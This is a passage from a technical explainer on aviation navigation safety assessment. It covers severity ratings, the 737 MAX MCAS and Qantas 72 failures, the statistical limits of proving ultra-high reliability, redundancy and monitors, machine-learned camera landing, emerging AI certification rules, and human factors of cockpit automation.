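The continuity figure is equivalent to about one outage every 2,000 hours. During the last 15 seconds before touchdown, the standard's limit on the chance of a lost signal is at least 4,000 times its limit for a false one. An approach from ten nautical miles at 140 knots takes a little over four minutes, and over that period the chance of a lost signal can reach 34 in a million, nearly 70,000 times the limit for a false one.

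The gap exists because a lost signal triggers an alert and a go-around, while a false one triggers neither. If the designer wants lost signals in the last 15 seconds to cause no more accidents than false ones, then under the limits above the go-around can fail at most once in every 4,000 attempts. There may be no other safeguard against a false signal, so almost all of the safety has to come from the signal itself.

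Designers can use monitors to turn misleading guidance into lost guidance. A monitor at the transmitter compares the signal with what it should be and switches the transmitter off if they differ. A more sensitive monitor catches more false signals but also causes more unnecessary shutdowns, so it improves integrity but reduces continuity. This is a good exchange during most of an approach, but in the last few seconds an unnecessary shutdown is itself dangerous.

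The integrity figure covers only the signal the transmitter radiates. The localizer at Munich was working properly when a departing aircraft distorted its beam, so the 777 would still have left the runway even if the airport had fully met Level 3. A rating for guidance has to cover the whole path from the transmitter to the aircraft's controls.

### Approach guidance rated in three phases

The table below applies the procedure to one function, guiding an airliner down an ILS approach to an automatic landing in fog. The ratings are illustrative and assume high ground near the airport, an autopilot in control, and a crew that can't see the runway before touchdown.

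| Phase | Guidance lost, with an alert | Guidance misleading, with no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Minor. The crew plans a different approach or airport. | Minor, provided that the error comes to light before the approach. |
| Approach, down to 100 feet | Major. The crew goes around in fog, near high ground. | Catastrophic. The aircraft can descend into the ground or an obstacle beside the path. |
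| Last 100 feet | Hazardous. About eight seconds remain, and the wheels may touch during the go-around. | Catastrophic. The aircraft can land beside the runway or hit the ground too hard. |

Some of these ratings are debatable. An engineer could call the loss of guidance on approach minor, because the FAA treats a go-around as part of normal operation and estimates that one happens on about one in 1,400 flights. The hazardous rating in the last 100 feet depends on the go-around function still working after guidance is lost. If the same failure disabled both, the rating would have to be catastrophic.

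The most important argument is about misleading guidance on approach. Pilots check their height against their distance from the runway at set points, and on a three-degree slope they should be about 1,300 feet above the runway at four nautical miles. A designer who assumes that the crew will notice a wrong reading and climb away could lower the rating from catastrophic to hazardous. That would make the acceptable failure rate 100 times higher and lift the ban on single failures, without any change to the equipment.

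### Credit for a quick pilot response

The FAA permits this kind of credit only if the manufacturer verifies that the aircraft gives the crew the indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to take the right action in time. The action must not demand exceptional skill or strength or interfere with other safety tasks. Crew action may reduce the effects of a failure, but the FAA says manufacturers should not use it in place of sound design.

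If the conditions are met, the analysis treats the crew's response as successful, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. The analysis cannot give partial credit for pilots who are expected to respond correctly 99 times in 100.

That can be a large error. Suppose a failure would be catastrophic if the crew did nothing, but the designer rates it as major because the crew will respond. The equipment may now fail once in 100,000 hours instead of once in a billion. For the aircraft to be as safe as a catastrophic rating would have made it, crews can get the response wrong only once in 10,000 failures:

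catastrophic outcomes per hour = equipment failures per hour × share of failures the crew mishandles

If they get it wrong once in 100 times, a catastrophic outcome occurs once every ten million hours, 100 times the limit, but the rating is the same in both cases.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's rating of failures in the 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) shows how such a rating can go wrong. MCAS was a flight control function and did no navigation. The account below follows the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report on the design's certification, which the agency issued while the crash investigations were still under way.

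The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engine housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was high. An aircraft stalls if this angle gets too large. Boeing added MCAS to counter the nose-up push. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to lower the nose. A high reading from one of the two angle sensors was enough to trigger it. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

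Boeing rated a failure in which MCAS wrongly moved the stabilizer as far as MCAS could move it as "major" in normal flight. The company assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, counter it with the ordinary controls, immediately relieve the heavy forces on the control column, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. That procedure is to turn off the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches and then adjust the stabilizer by hand.

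Boeing had pilots test the failure in a simulator. The engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would have moved it, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate a cause, such as a faulty angle sensor, which would have set off several other warnings at the same time. Those warnings were missing from both the simulator and the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots assess it again in a simulator, and left the rating unchanged.

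On 29 October 2018, the left sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft took off from Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started. The captain's airspeed and altitude displays disagreed with the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and it did so more than 20 times over the last six minutes. The crew countered these movements with the switches on the control wheel, but did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

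A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, along with the stick shaker and conflicting displays. They countered several nose-down movements before the captain turned the system off with the cutout switches. He turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight.

On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told crews to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees just after take-off from Addis Ababa. After the second nose-down movement, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the stabilizer was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling hard to stay level. Data from the last 32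 seconds suggest that the switches were back on. MCAS acted once more and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people aboard.

A severity rating has to reflect what ordinary crews will do, even though the first Lion Air crew showed that pilots could survive the failure and the NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with the FAA's requirements and guidance. The three crews on these flights responded to the failure in three different ways, and two lost their aircraft. Three flights are far too few to calculate a rate, but if crews mishandled the failure only once in 10,000 times, the chance of two or more losses in three flights would be about three in 100 million.

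The major rating also affected the design by allowing a system that one faulty sensor could set off, which a catastrophic rating would have ruled out. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors, switches MCAS off if they disagree, and limits how often and how far MCAS can move the stabilizer.

### What changed after the 737 MAX

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every warning that could accompany a failure. It also asked the agency to require the same of other airliners' manufacturers and to alert foreign regulators. It wanted tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and rules requiring manufacturers to use them. In the last two recommendations, it asked for design standards for equipment that shows pilots which problem to deal with first, and then for that equipment to be installed.

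The US Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. To implement one of the Act's instructions, the FAA placed more emphasis in the 2024 circular on documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. Designers should now also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. In complicated cases where specialists' judgement isn't enough, designers may need to test the crew's response in a simulator or in flight.

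The 2024 rule that accompanied the circular did less about pilots. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, all made before the 737 MAX crashes. The circular also keeps the all-or-nothing credit. Once a manufacturer has shown that the crew can recognise a failure and has time to deal with it, the manufacturer may treat their response as successful in its analysis.

Work on the underlying problem has been slow. An advisory committee recommended that safety analyses include several failure modes, the skills that can be expected of crews, and errors in flying by hand, and the FAA replied that it would evaluate its existing rules and standards (FAA, 2022). Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the agency aimed to issue revised guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025. In October 2024, human factors advisers told the FAA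 that research on how alerts should direct a crew's attention after a system failure was still urgently needed and might take several years (FAA, 2024).

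## How much evidence a catastrophic rating demands

A catastrophic rating allows a failure at most once in a billion flight hours, and the manufacturer has to convince a regulator that the design achieves this. Flying the system and counting its failures can support modest claims, but not one this strong. Suppose a new automatic landing function completes 100 demonstration landings without a fault. A function that failed on 3% of landings would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same, so the demonstrations give 95% confidence only that the function fails on fewer than about 3% of landings.

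### What failure-free hours can prove

The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ that brings this chance down to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / T, or about 3 / T

The table shows how long it takes to collect enough failure-free hours if each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year.

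| Failure rate to support | Failure-free hours needed | With one aircraft | With 5,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 years | 1 week |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10,000 years | 2 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 million years | 200 years |

A single failure raises the bound to 4.7 / T, so the total needed grows to 4.7 billion hours. With no failures, accepting 50% confidence instead of 95% cuts the total to about 690 million hours, which would still take the large fleet 46 years. The strictest international limit on false guidance from an ILS transmitter is set per landing, at 0.5 in a billion. Supporting it with 95% confidence would take six billion landings without a failure, or 155 years of the world's airline traffic at the 2025 level.

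Two papers from 1993 used this arithmetic to challenge the way regulators approve software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a computer that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli noted that such systems are so expensive that manufacturers can rarely afford to test more than ten.

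Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing should put its chance of running another t hours without failing at t₀ / (t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds of another thousand, but only about one chance in a thousand of another million. To have even odds of a million hours after so short a test, the observer must have thought them almost that likely before the test started.

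### Why fixing faults and simulating flights are not enough

Engineers fix faults as they appear during testing, and statistical models can extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures. Butler and Finelli applied one such model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six stages of repair. The model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 faults before the program met the target, and that the last of these would take an average of 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, this average ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

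Repairs tend to improve reliability less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system in which nearly twelve times as much testing lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testing done before a change is weaker evidence about the program after it.

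Computers have become much faster since 1993, which changes part of the argument. Ten thousand computers, each simulating flight at 100 times normal speed, would complete three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible. But the test equipment, or the program that judges each answer, could still be wrong. A simulation also includes only the conditions its makers put in. Boeing's simulator trials of the MCAS failure left out the other warnings a faulty sensor would set off, so repeating the trials would not have tested the effect of those warnings.

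### What design, process and history can add

DO-178, aviation's software standard, requires careful work rather than a failure rate, and it requires more of that work as the possible consequences of a fault get worse. If a fault could be catastrophic, engineers have to trace every requirement into the code and back, and people other than the programmers have to check much of the result. Tests must show that each condition in each decision can change the outcome by itself. According to Littlewood and Strigini, some engineers have used the 1993 arguments to defend this approach, on the grounds that it isn't sensible to demand an impossible measurement.

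There is a good case for the approach. Careful development is evidence that a program has no dangerous fault at all, rather than evidence that it fails at a certain low rate. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini call this evidence for a "probability of perfection". Suppose it justifies 90% confidence that a program contains no fault that could destroy the aircraft. The chance that such a fault ever destroys one is then at most 10%, however long the fleet flies. That is lower than the risk from a program that exactly meets the one-in-a-billion limit, which would have about a 31% chance of destroying an aircraft over the working life of a large fleet.

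But if the program is in the other 10%, its fault could cause a failure every few thousand hours. Ordinary testing helps here, because a few hundred thousand hours without a failure make so high a failure rate very unlikely. Testing and careful development thus partly compensate for each other's limits, which is the strongest version of the reply to the 1993 papers.

The 90% is hard to justify. If a development method has succeeded in n projects out of n, and the observer started with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1) / (n + 2). After 20 successes this is 95%. But a project counts as a success only if its product really was ultra-reliable, which nobody can know until a fleet has flown with it for decades. The next project also has to resemble the earlier ones, and there is no agreed way to measure resemblance for software. Littlewood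 and Strigini ask, for example, how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system.

Mathematical proof can completely settle some questions, such as whether a program ever issues a steering command without agreement between two of its parts. But a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which can leave something out. The autopilot at Munich could have followed its specification perfectly and still left the runway if the specification omitted the possibility of another aircraft bending the beam.

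The reply is most convincing for a small change to a design with a long service record, and much less convincing for a new function with new software. For a new function, the designer can try to rely less on the software. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue for using few interacting parts that fail in simple ways, so that analysis stays manageable. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, did not allow claims of a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for any safety-critical software. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safety equipment.

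### Redundancy and shared failures

Engineers usually build a very reliable system from less reliable parts by fitting several channels, each able to do the whole job. Suppose two channels each fail once in 10,000 hours, and both are working at the start of an hour. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail during that hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or one in 100 million.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures are common-cause failures, which disable the other channel too. Those failures occur at 1% of 10⁻⁴, or once in a million hours. The general formula for two channels, where β is the shared fraction and λ is the probability that one channel fails in an hour, is:

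probability that both fail ≈ βλ + ((1 − β)λ)²

| Number of channels | All fail independently | All fail from a shared cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | About 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | About 1 in a million |

Under the table's assumption that a shared cause disables every channel, adding a third channel barely lowers the probability of total failure. To bring the probability of failure from a shared cause down to one in a billion, the designer would have to show that no more than one failure in 100,000 has a shared cause. Separate power supplies, wiring and locations help prevent shared hardware failures, but they don't protect against a design fault, because identical programs that receive the same input produce the same error.

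Designers sometimes have separate teams write programs for the same task and compare the outputs. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of this idea, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average a version failed on seven inputs in 10,000, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams have no contact, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two versions independently fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one input in a million, but here both fail on one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design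 diversity*, conclude that different versions can still be expected to give some improvement over a single one.

A designer cannot simply test whether the shared failures are rare enough. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and should, if independent, fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers could easily mistake this for proof of independence.

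### What a monitor contributes

A monitor needs to do much less than a second full channel. It has to notice that an output is wrong, and it does not have to produce the right one. If it misses a share of the misleading outputs, the rate that remains is:

undetected misleading guidance = rate of misleading guidance × share the monitor misses

A channel that gives misleading guidance once in 100,000 hours needs a monitor that misses at most one case in 10,000 to reduce undetected misleading guidance to once in a billion hours.

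Supporting the channel's rate takes about 300,000 failure-free hours. Supporting the monitor's detection rate takes about 30,000 deliberately inserted faults with none missed, because the 3 / T rule works for trials as well as hours. Both tests are still demanding, but a large manufacturer could finish them, and they replace the three billion hours that would otherwise be needed.

Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the monitor catches the channel's real failures at least as reliably as it caught the inserted ones. If 1% of the real failures come from a sensor that the monitor also uses, the monitor will miss them however well it did in the trials. It will then detect at most 99% of real failures, and misleading guidance will get through at least once in ten million hours, which is 100 times the limit.

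Detecting a fault also leaves the aircraft without guidance from that channel. The design has to make that loss survivable, because otherwise the loss would itself be a catastrophic failure.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched nose-down, throwing almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigator, traced the cause to false data from one unit and a gap in the software meant to reject such data.

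The A330 has three units that measure airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and the aircraft's motion. Two minutes before the upset, one of them began sending occasional false values, or spikes, in all its data. Many probably occurred because its processor attached the value of one quantity to the label of another. The unit still marked its angle-of-attack readings as valid. The other two units worked normally throughout.

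Three primary computers controlled the A330's elevators, and each compared the three angle-of-attack readings. The ATSB report describes how the comparison worked:

1. While all three readings agreed, the computer used the average of readings 1 and 2.
2. If either of these moved well away from the middle reading, the computer used its last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the disagreement lasted more than one second, the computer rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
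4. Otherwise, at the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computer accepted the next readings as valid and returned to the average.

A single short spike did no harm, but the last step let a second spike straight into the average if it was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ran out. Airbus's simulations indicate that the true angle was about 2.3 degrees and that the spike read 50.6. The average came to about 26 degrees, which would mean the aircraft was about to stall. The aircraft lost 650 feet after two protective functions moved the elevators 10 degrees to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on its pitch.

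The redundant computers did not prevent a second upset. The first computer's internal check found a mismatch between its two halves, so control passed to the others, but they processed the same false data with the same rule. Less than three minutes after the first upset, with the second computer in charge, the aircraft pitched down again and lost about 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed.

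When designing the A330, Airbus considered the danger of two units being wrong together and judged it extremely improbable, but it did not consider frequent spikes from one unit. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations in 1991 and 1992 all failed to reveal this omission.

The unit's fault appeared three times in 128 million hours of operation, and the gap in the software pushed an aircraft's nose down only once in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister type, the A340. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous rather than catastrophic and found the rate acceptable for that class, which allows one event in ten million flight hours. The observed rate is within that limit, but with only one event, the 95% upper bound is about one in six million, which is above it. The record is therefore consistent with the requirement but doesn't prove that the aircraft met it.

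The hazardous class was appropriate partly because the designers had limited the protective functions near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if the high reading lasted two seconds, and the computers would reject a faulty unit after one second. The other function worked only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up. When Airbus simulated the failure just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

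Airbus first gave crews a procedure for the fault, then redesigned the software so that, according to the ATSB, false data from any one of the three units can no longer affect the calculation. The units' manufacturer improved their self-test, but investigators never found what triggered the spikes. The software redesign therefore matters more, because it works whatever the trigger was.

### Landing by camera

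The software on flight 72 followed a written rule, so engineers could find the faulty step and replace it. A neural network trained to find a runway in camera images has no such rule to inspect, because its behaviour comes from the training images and the procedure that fitted the network to them. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) points out that designers often choose machine learning because they cannot write the desired behaviour as explicit logic. This lack of explicit logic weakens the usual software evidence, which depends on tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it.

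Cameras are appealing because they need no satellite signal or airport transmitter. A neural network marks the runway's corners in the image, and a computer works out the aircraft's position from the runway's known size and location. Developers usually report accuracy per image, while a severity rating limits failures per flight hour or per landing. There is no simple way to convert one into the other.

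A detector that is badly wrong on one image in 1,000 and processes 30 images a second will make about seven errors, on average, in the 7,200 images of a four-minute approach. Scattered errors hardly matter, because the computer can smooth over one odd position among 30. Errors become dangerous when they persist for a few seconds in the same direction. If errors were independent, the chance that 30 particular images in a row were all wrong would be 10⁻⁹⁰, which is too low to be credible. At the other extreme, low sun or snow could make every image wrong on one approach in 1,000 and none wrong on the rest. That detector would have the same published accuracy as a harmless one with independent errors, but it would fail two million times as often as the limit for false ILS guidance allows.

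Only a count of failed approaches can show how often a detector makes dangerous errors. A thousand images from one approach provide little more evidence than a single trial, since they all show the same runway in the same weather. If a detector handles 3,000 varied approaches without a dangerous error, that supports a rate of at most about one in 1,000 approaches, however many images the test set contains.

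Developers can also have the system estimate its own uncertainty, for example with conformal prediction. They measure how far the network's predicted runway outline is from the true one in images it has not trained on, and choose a margin wide enough to cover the error in, say, 99% of them. In use, the system adds this margin to every prediction. If the new images come from the same range of conditions, the margin will cover the error about 99% of the time.

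The technique is still limited by the amount of test data. With n test images, the lowest error rate it can guarantee is 1 / (n + 1), so 10,000 images can guarantee a rate of about one in 10,000 at best. Guaranteeing one in a billion would take about a billion independent images. That guarantee would also be an average over all conditions, so a detector could have a far higher error rate in snow.

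Another check works on each image as it arrives. Four runway corners give eight measurements, and the aircraft's position and orientation need only six. The extra two show whether the corners are consistent with one another, much as extra satellites let a GPS receiver detect a false signal. The check will catch a single misplaced corner if the error is large enough, but if the network marks all four corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the measurements will still agree. The calculated position will then be wrong by the distance between the runways.

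### Bounding a complex system with a simpler one

If nobody can show that a learned function is reliable enough by itself, the designer can limit the harm it could do. In run-time assurance, the complex function steers the aircraft while a simpler monitor checks that the aircraft stays within a safe boundary. If the aircraft is about to cross that boundary, a switch disconnects the complex function and a simple backup takes over, for example by climbing away. The complex function then needs a good but not perfect record, while the monitor, switch and backup need the full evidence for a catastrophic rating. These three parts are small enough for engineers to test and analyse thoroughly.

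The boundary must leave room for the recovery. Take the earlier example of an aircraft drifting sideways at 3.2 metres a second with a 40-metre margin. If the monitor's position error can reach 10 metres, the boundary must allow for all of it. The aircraft drifts another 3.2 metres if the switch takes a second to act, and 4.8 metres more if the backup then takes three seconds to slow the drift steadily to zero. The monitor must therefore act when it measures a deviation of 22 metres, so the complex function can use little more than half of the margin. A less accurate monitor would have to act earlier and would cause more unnecessary go-arounds.

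The probabilities multiply as they do for any monitor. Suppose the complex function heads for the boundary once in 1,000 hours. The monitor, switch and backup together can then fail at most once in a million demands. If the designer follows the British nuclear guideline and claims no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for the software in those three parts, the complex function must head for the boundary 100 times less often, at most once in 100,000 hours. Showing that takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which is expensive but possible.

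The monitor must also determine the aircraft's position without relying on the function it checks. This is the hardest requirement for camera landing. A monitor that uses the same camera can share its errors, while one that uses an ILS depends on the ground equipment that the camera was meant to replace. In general, a sensor accurate enough to catch a 20-metre error on final approach is almost accurate enough to guide the landing. Monitoring is much easier farther from the runway, because an inertial unit and a terrain map can show that the aircraft is heading for a hillside even if neither could be used to find the runway.

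Alves and colleagues, writing for NASA about flying with smaller crews, observe that current safety assurance relies on the automation handing authority to a human when something goes wrong. Run-time assurance hands it to a simple backup system instead. This can help when a pilot has too little time to react, but only if the backup has a safe manoeuvre available. Disconnecting a failed landing function 20 feet above the runway does not help if the backup can neither land nor climb away from there.

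### Rules for learned systems in late 2026

The severity classes and their limits apply to learned systems as to any other equipment. EASA told Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026 that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. Regulators and industry are still working out which evidence can replace requirements traced into code.

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which extends the development process to the data and the training. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training and test data represent them, and records how the model was trained. The developer must then show that the model performs well on data it has not seen and is robust to small changes in its input. An EASA-funded research project on practical methods for these steps published its final report in 2024. The steps make a learned system easier to trust, but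 they don't produce a failure rate, which is the same objection Littlewood and Strigini raised about careful software development. There are also fewer past projects to show that learning assurance works.

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, intended to be general enough for use across aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply this framework to particular fields of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, still described the agency as moving toward such requirements, and EASA's list of its recent work that month included only the first proposal.

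EASA's technical guidance covers more than the proposed rules do. EASA released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper on AI in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds applications in which no human supervises the operation on the spot, and techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that continue to learn in use, and it favours starting with lower-risk applications. Every failure-free hour counts as evidence for a system that no longer changes, but if a system keeps learning, its earlier hours may not count as evidence for its current version.

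The FAA also looks to industry standards in its roadmap, but the most important one is late. SAE International, a US engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main product will be a standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation at an FAA meeting that August, gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting material and a study of reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027.

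## Deciding whether a function that can be automated should be

A navigation function can meet its reliability requirement and still make flying more dangerous, because automating one task changes how well the crew performs the others. Wiener and Curry (1980) raised this problem in *Flight-Deck Automation*. Microprocessors were making it practical to automate almost any cockpit function, they wrote, so designers had to ask whether they should. They doubted that automation always makes a flight safer and suspected that airliners might already have too much of it.

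### What worried Wiener and Curry

Wiener and Curry did not oppose automation. Congress mandated the ground proximity warning system in 1974, and they credited it with a dramatic fall in collisions with terrain despite its frequent false alarms. They also expected automation to save fuel, and using 3% less could have raised one large US airline's profits by 23%.

Their doubts came from accidents and incidents in which automation had led crews into mistakes. In 1979, a twin-engine Nord 262 took off from Los Angeles with a device that detects a loss of engine power and turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air. The device was meant to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A broken hose triggered it on the right engine, which was running normally. The crew then shut down the left engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

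Other cases involved navigation. One crew typed a northern latitude into the inertial system when the aircraft was in the southern hemisphere. Neither the crew nor the system detected the error until after take-off, and the aircraft had to turn back because the system could not be reset in flight. On another flight, the autopilot turned the wrong way over a checkpoint. The pilot noticed immediately but did not act until the aircraft had turned more than 45 degrees.

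These cases show how automation can fail, but not how often. Wiener and Curry also had no count of the accidents the same equipment had prevented. Some of their reports came from a cockpit newsletter and were too brief to show whether the equipment was faulty or the crew had set it up wrongly.

Wiener and Curry's most useful idea for a designer is that controlling the aircraft and checking on it are separate tasks, and either can be automated without the other. An autopilot automates control while the pilots do the checking, and a terrain warning computer automates checking by monitoring the height while a pilot flies. People are poor at watching for rare events, so automating the checking often relieves pilots of the work they do worst and keeps them in practice at flying. The drawback is the number of alarms. Wiener and Curry counted 188 warnings and cautions on the Boeing 707 and 455 on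 the 747.

They also proposed guidelines for designers and airlines, including these:

- Make the system's operation easy to interpret, so that the crew can detect and diagnose a fault.
- Make the system do the task the way its users want. Many pilots avoided one autopilot mode because it rocked the wings.
- Keep peaks of workload down, because a busy crew stops monitoring first.
- Train crews to use automation as a helper when they are busy, since a computer can hardly tell when they are overloaded.
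- Train, motivate and evaluate crews to monitor well.
- Expose crews in training to every kind of alert and to many combinations of alerts.

The last guideline anticipated, by more than three decades, the problem of the warnings missing from Boeing's 737 MAX simulator trials. But Wiener and Curry admitted that some of their guidelines conflict, and these six mostly concern how to automate a function well. They include no criterion for deciding against automation. *Human Factors of Flight-deck Automation* (Boehm-Davis, Curry and colleagues, 1981) records a workshop where NASA and industry discussed whether functions should always be automated and produced a list of research questions.

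### Judging the effect on people first

Parasuraman and colleagues divided a function into four stages and proposed criteria for deciding how far to automate each one. The designer first considers how automation would affect four aspects of human performance: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The designer then considers reliability, the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and how easily the system fits with others.

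The table applies these criteria to a system that would choose the diversion airport after an engine failure. The answers are illustrative.

| Criterion | Likely effect if the system chooses |
|---|---|
| Mental workload | Lower, when the crew is busiest |
| Awareness of the situation | Lower, because the crew no longer compares weather, runways and terrain |
| Complacency | Higher, if the choice is nearly always good |
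| Skill | Lower, because the crew loses practice at choosing |
| Reliability | Depends on up-to-date weather and runway data |
| Cost of a wrong choice | Very high, if there is fuel for only one approach |

Wiener and Curry used the same example and predicted that the pilot would keep the final choice because of its complexity, the cost of the software, legal liability and social pressure. The criteria also support leaving the final choice to the pilot. If the system ranks the airports and displays its reasons, the crew has much less work to do but still has to look at the options.

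The criteria include no rule for deciding how much loss of awareness is acceptable for a given reduction in workload. But they do prevent the common mistake of measuring the machine's reliability and assuming that the people around it will perform as they did before.

### How the remaining work gets harder

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why that assumption fails, writing mainly about industrial plants but drawing some examples from aircraft. A designer who thinks that operators are unreliable will automate as many of their tasks as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

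Bainbridge cites experiments indicating that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. A person also cannot check every decision of a computer that works faster and uses more information than the person does. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, yet the computer may have been installed because human judgement was not good enough.

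Taking over is even harder, because manual skill fades without use, especially the timing and size of control movements. The operator takes over when something is wrong, and so needs more skill than usual. The operator also needs a sense of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. A pilot who has to take over on final approach may have five seconds to do so.

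Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they gained from years of running it by hand, and that their successors won't have that experience.

Airlines had already seen signs that pilots could lose skills by relying on automation. Wiener and Curry quote a training manager whose good first officers seemed inactive or complacent when they moved to the older Boeing 707 after only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. The airline doubled their en-route training time. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited such a loss of skill. Some pilots regularly switched off the autopilot to stay in practice.

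In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simple simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched the engine gauges and corrected most faults. When the routine's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes, they caught about four fifths. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

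The volunteers weren't airline pilots, and the routine failed far more often than certified equipment does, so the percentages don't transfer to a cockpit. But airline crews probably also stop checking a system that behaves consistently when they have other work to do, and on approach they always have other work.

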